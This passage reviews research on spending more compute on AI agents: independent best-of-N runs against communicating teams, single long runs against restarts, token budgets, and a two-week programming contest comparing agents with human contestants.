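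A team of ten agents uses as much compute as ten single agents, so the compute for 100 single agents is enough for ten teams. If team and single-agent scores have the same standard deviation, the best of ten teams should match or beat the best of 100 agents when the average team score is at least 0.97 standard deviations higher. On Graph Node Classification, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100 agents and 92.1 for the best of ten teams, close to the measured 81.5 and 95.1.

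The formula predicted which method would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but the predicted margin was often wrong. On KDA Chunk Forward, it predicted a 1% gain for teams, but the measured gain was 40%. The formula uses a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so it predicted that the best of 100 agents would score 15.5, while the agents' actual scores cluster just below 12. Best-of-N can therefore level off even faster than the formula predicts when all the agents run into the same limit.

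### One large team, a manager or a stronger model

Wang and colleagues also tried putting all 100 agents into one team on four tasks. Ten teams of ten beat the single team by 8–30%, and on two of the tasks the single team scored below the best of 100 independent agents. In the formula, a single team gains nothing from the spread because there is only one score to choose from. The 100-agent teams also did worse than teams of 64 on all four tasks. Copying may be one reason, since it can pull a large group towards one approach. In one team of nine, six of the other eight members resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. But each 100-agent team was run only once or twice. Some of the loss may also come from the forum, because the list of posts showed these teams only the newest 100 and any unread ones.

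Adding a manager also hurt performance. On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with one agent that assigned work to the other nine, and these teams did worse than independent agents at every budget. Workers had to wait for the manager and could not see each other's findings.

Teams helped less consistently with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Of the eight tasks, teams led at every budget on three and tied with independent agents on three. Independent agents led by about a point on Carleson Formalization, and they led on the security exercise until both methods reached the maximum score. Teams helped little on tasks where single agents already did well.

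Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, found that single agents also level off over several days when packing irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The best of 12 independent runs by Claude Opus 4.6, each up to 72 hours long, filled 89.3% of the rectangle. The better of two four-agent teams filled 92.2%, and the two teams used eight agents in total instead of 12.

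### Running longer or starting again

An agent can spend extra hours continuing its work instead of starting again. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) compares the two approaches on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 when it made six separate two-hour attempts and kept the best. Both methods took 12 hours and used the same scorer, so the 6.9-point difference comes from the agent keeping its files, earlier scores and notes on what had failed.

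Wang and colleagues found the opposite on Graph Node Classification, an *EdgeBench* task. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12, while the better of two six-hour runs scored 57.6. The two results come from different models and from separate attempts of different lengths. A two-hour attempt may end while the agent is still improving quickly, whereas Qwen3.8-27B had almost stopped improving by the sixth hour. Across all 134 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8's score rose from 39.0 to 48.1 points between the second and sixth hours, but only to 51.3 by the twelfth.

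*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested when restarting helps, using recorded runs from two benchmarks. AutoLab has 36 research-engineering tasks of 2 to 12 hours, and FrontierSWE has 34 software tasks of up to 20 hours. Both benchmarks recorded scores during the runs, so Zheng and colleagues could calculate the effect that cutting a run short and giving its remaining time to another run would have had.

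| Rule | AutoLab (points out of 100) | FrontierSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new run when the agent stops early | +4.4 | +3.5 |
| Replace a run that is still working after 10% of the time | −5.8 | −5.1 |

The first rule helps because agents often stop long before the deadline. On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the allowed time. The second rule discards work the agent could have built on. Even when an AutoLab run had gone 30% of its time without improving, continuing it beat starting a new one by 6.2 points. These calculations assume an agent would behave the same way if it knew it had less time.

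Small tasks with quick feedback show a similar pattern. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same number of tokens for best-of-N and for a loop in which it revised its code after seeing the results. On 15 hard programming tasks, best-of-N solved 80% with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, while the loop rose from 58% to 93%. Revision overtakes repeated sampling only when the budget allows at least a few rounds.

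An agent can also start again without losing all its earlier work. Zheng and colleagues describe a method that periodically copies the best run so far into several new runs. At equal compute, this method beat both single runs and best-of-N. Zhuang and colleagues compared their system, which returns the agent to an earlier point in the same run, with a complete restart that kept notes from earlier attempts. Their system did modestly better on short tasks and much better on longer ones.

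### Success against token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measured how success changes as a run gets more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Agents could submit repeatedly, and in half of the runs they were told whether each submission was correct. A program replaced older history with a summary, so runs could continue past the context ceiling that Li and colleagues' agents reached.

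Agents solved harder tasks when they had larger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's own security set only after using at least 10 million tokens. Tasks that take a skilled person longer also need more tokens, roughly millions for an hour of human work and billions for a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an agent that fails at the limit might still solve the task with more tokens.

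On public benchmarks, the benefit of more computation depended on how much evaluators already allow. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, though McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 of the problems. On SWE-bench Pro, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, exceeding the usual small budget added almost nothing.

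Newer models solved more tasks in at least two independent runs, particularly harder ones on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the security tasks, and they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. AISI estimated that the strongest models have an 80% success rate on security tasks that take humans about two hours when the models can use 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take 14 hours when they can use 50 million. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks.

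McFadyen and colleagues also calculated whether a fixed number of tokens is more effective in one long run or ten short ones. The table shows averages over the six models, with a perfect selector choosing the best of the ten runs.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, same total tokens | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 |
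| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 |

Short runs helped most on the last two benchmarks, where the model answers questions without tools. On the other three, which require many steps in a working environment, ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budgets, because at smaller budgets each short run ended before it could finish the work. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with ten short ones, even though a perfect selector chose among the ten.

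### People and agents in a two-week contest

Repeated sampling can serve as a yardstick for how well an agent uses extra time. Suppose that each attempt gets a random score from the same distribution. If one contestant makes k attempts and another makes m, the first has the better best score with probability

k / (k + m)

Someone with eight attempts therefore beats someone with two 80% of the time. Each doubling of attempts gives 2-to-1 odds against the previous number, or 120 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to convert ratings into odds of winning. Repeated sampling produces a straight line when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of effort. A contestant who learns from earlier attempts can rise faster than the line, and one who runs out of ideas falls below it.

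Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each made five 24-hour runs on a problem from a 2022 programming contest. Contestants wrote programs to draw rectangles on a grid for the highest score, and the problem had no known best solution. During a run, the models could submit programs, see their scores and revise them. The human contestants had two weeks.

The agents improved quickly in the first few hours, then levelled off and fell below the repeated-sampling line by the end of the day. The top human contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days, rose above the line and overtook the agents by a wide margin. Repeated sampling therefore overestimated the agents' gains from later hours and underestimated the humans' gains.

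The comparison covers one contest, and its human groups were the top 10 and top 50 finishers. Choosing people by final rank favours those who improved late. The agents also had one day instead of 14, so the results are better evidence of how each side used its time than of who would win with equal time. If an agent's curve is below the line, new independent runs should help more than extra hours in the same run, as they did for Qwen3.8-27B on Graph Node Classification.

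### Tasks that a single run almost never solves

When a single run almost never succeeds, the gain formula gives best-of-N a success rate of only about N times the single-run rate. Improving each attempt can help far more. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a task requires a score three standard deviations above a single agent's average. One agent succeeds 0.13% of the time, and at least one of 100 agents succeeds 13% of the time. If a team of ten averages two standard deviations higher than a single agent, with the same spread, it succeeds 16% of the time, and at least one of ten teams (also 100 agents) succeeds 82% of the time.

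Park and colleagues provide the clearest experimental example, using ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small games whose rules the player must work out by playing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents working alone never completed the game LP85 in 64 attempts, but teams of five completed it in 13 of 20. The 64 failures are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 4.6% per agent, and even at that rate, at least one of five independent agents would succeed only 21% of the time. Extra moves alone don't explain the result either, because a single agent with five times the usual number of moves did much worse than the team.

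A team does not make every such task solvable. The five-agent teams never completed 21 of the 25 games, and they lost their advantage on LP85 when Park and colleagues gave each agent a fifth of the usual moves. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so the teams' failures were partly due to the model's ability.

Sharing work seems to help agents only when they can see partial progress. LP85 has several levels, so an agent can tell when a teammate has found something that works. In Carleson Formalization, each completed part of the proof remains in place, and a single agent filled 3.5% of the gaps on average while a team filled 23.2%. In Kimi-Linear Decode, most submissions scored zero and no agent had a working kernel for several hours, so there was little to share, and independent agents did better than teams. Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did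 no better than two separate ones on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent may have no reliable way to rank unfinished work.

Longer runs help if the agent is still making progress when its time runs out. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), 38 of 693 runs passed only after the first hour, and many unsuccessful runs were still gaining partial credit after that. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), extending circuit-design runs from two to six hours raised the pass rate by 14 to 20 points for all five models shown. But one of those models gained nothing from the extra hours at a low reasoning setting, where its failed runs stopped revising their circuits within the first hour.

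*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) provides a small counterexample on four tasks that an agent had failed in all five attempts with a limit of 30 calls. With the limit doubled to 60, the agent succeeded in one of 20 new attempts, at the seventeenth call, which was within the original limit. Seventeen of the 20 attempts ended because the agent made three invalid tool calls in a row, mostly after the thirtieth call.
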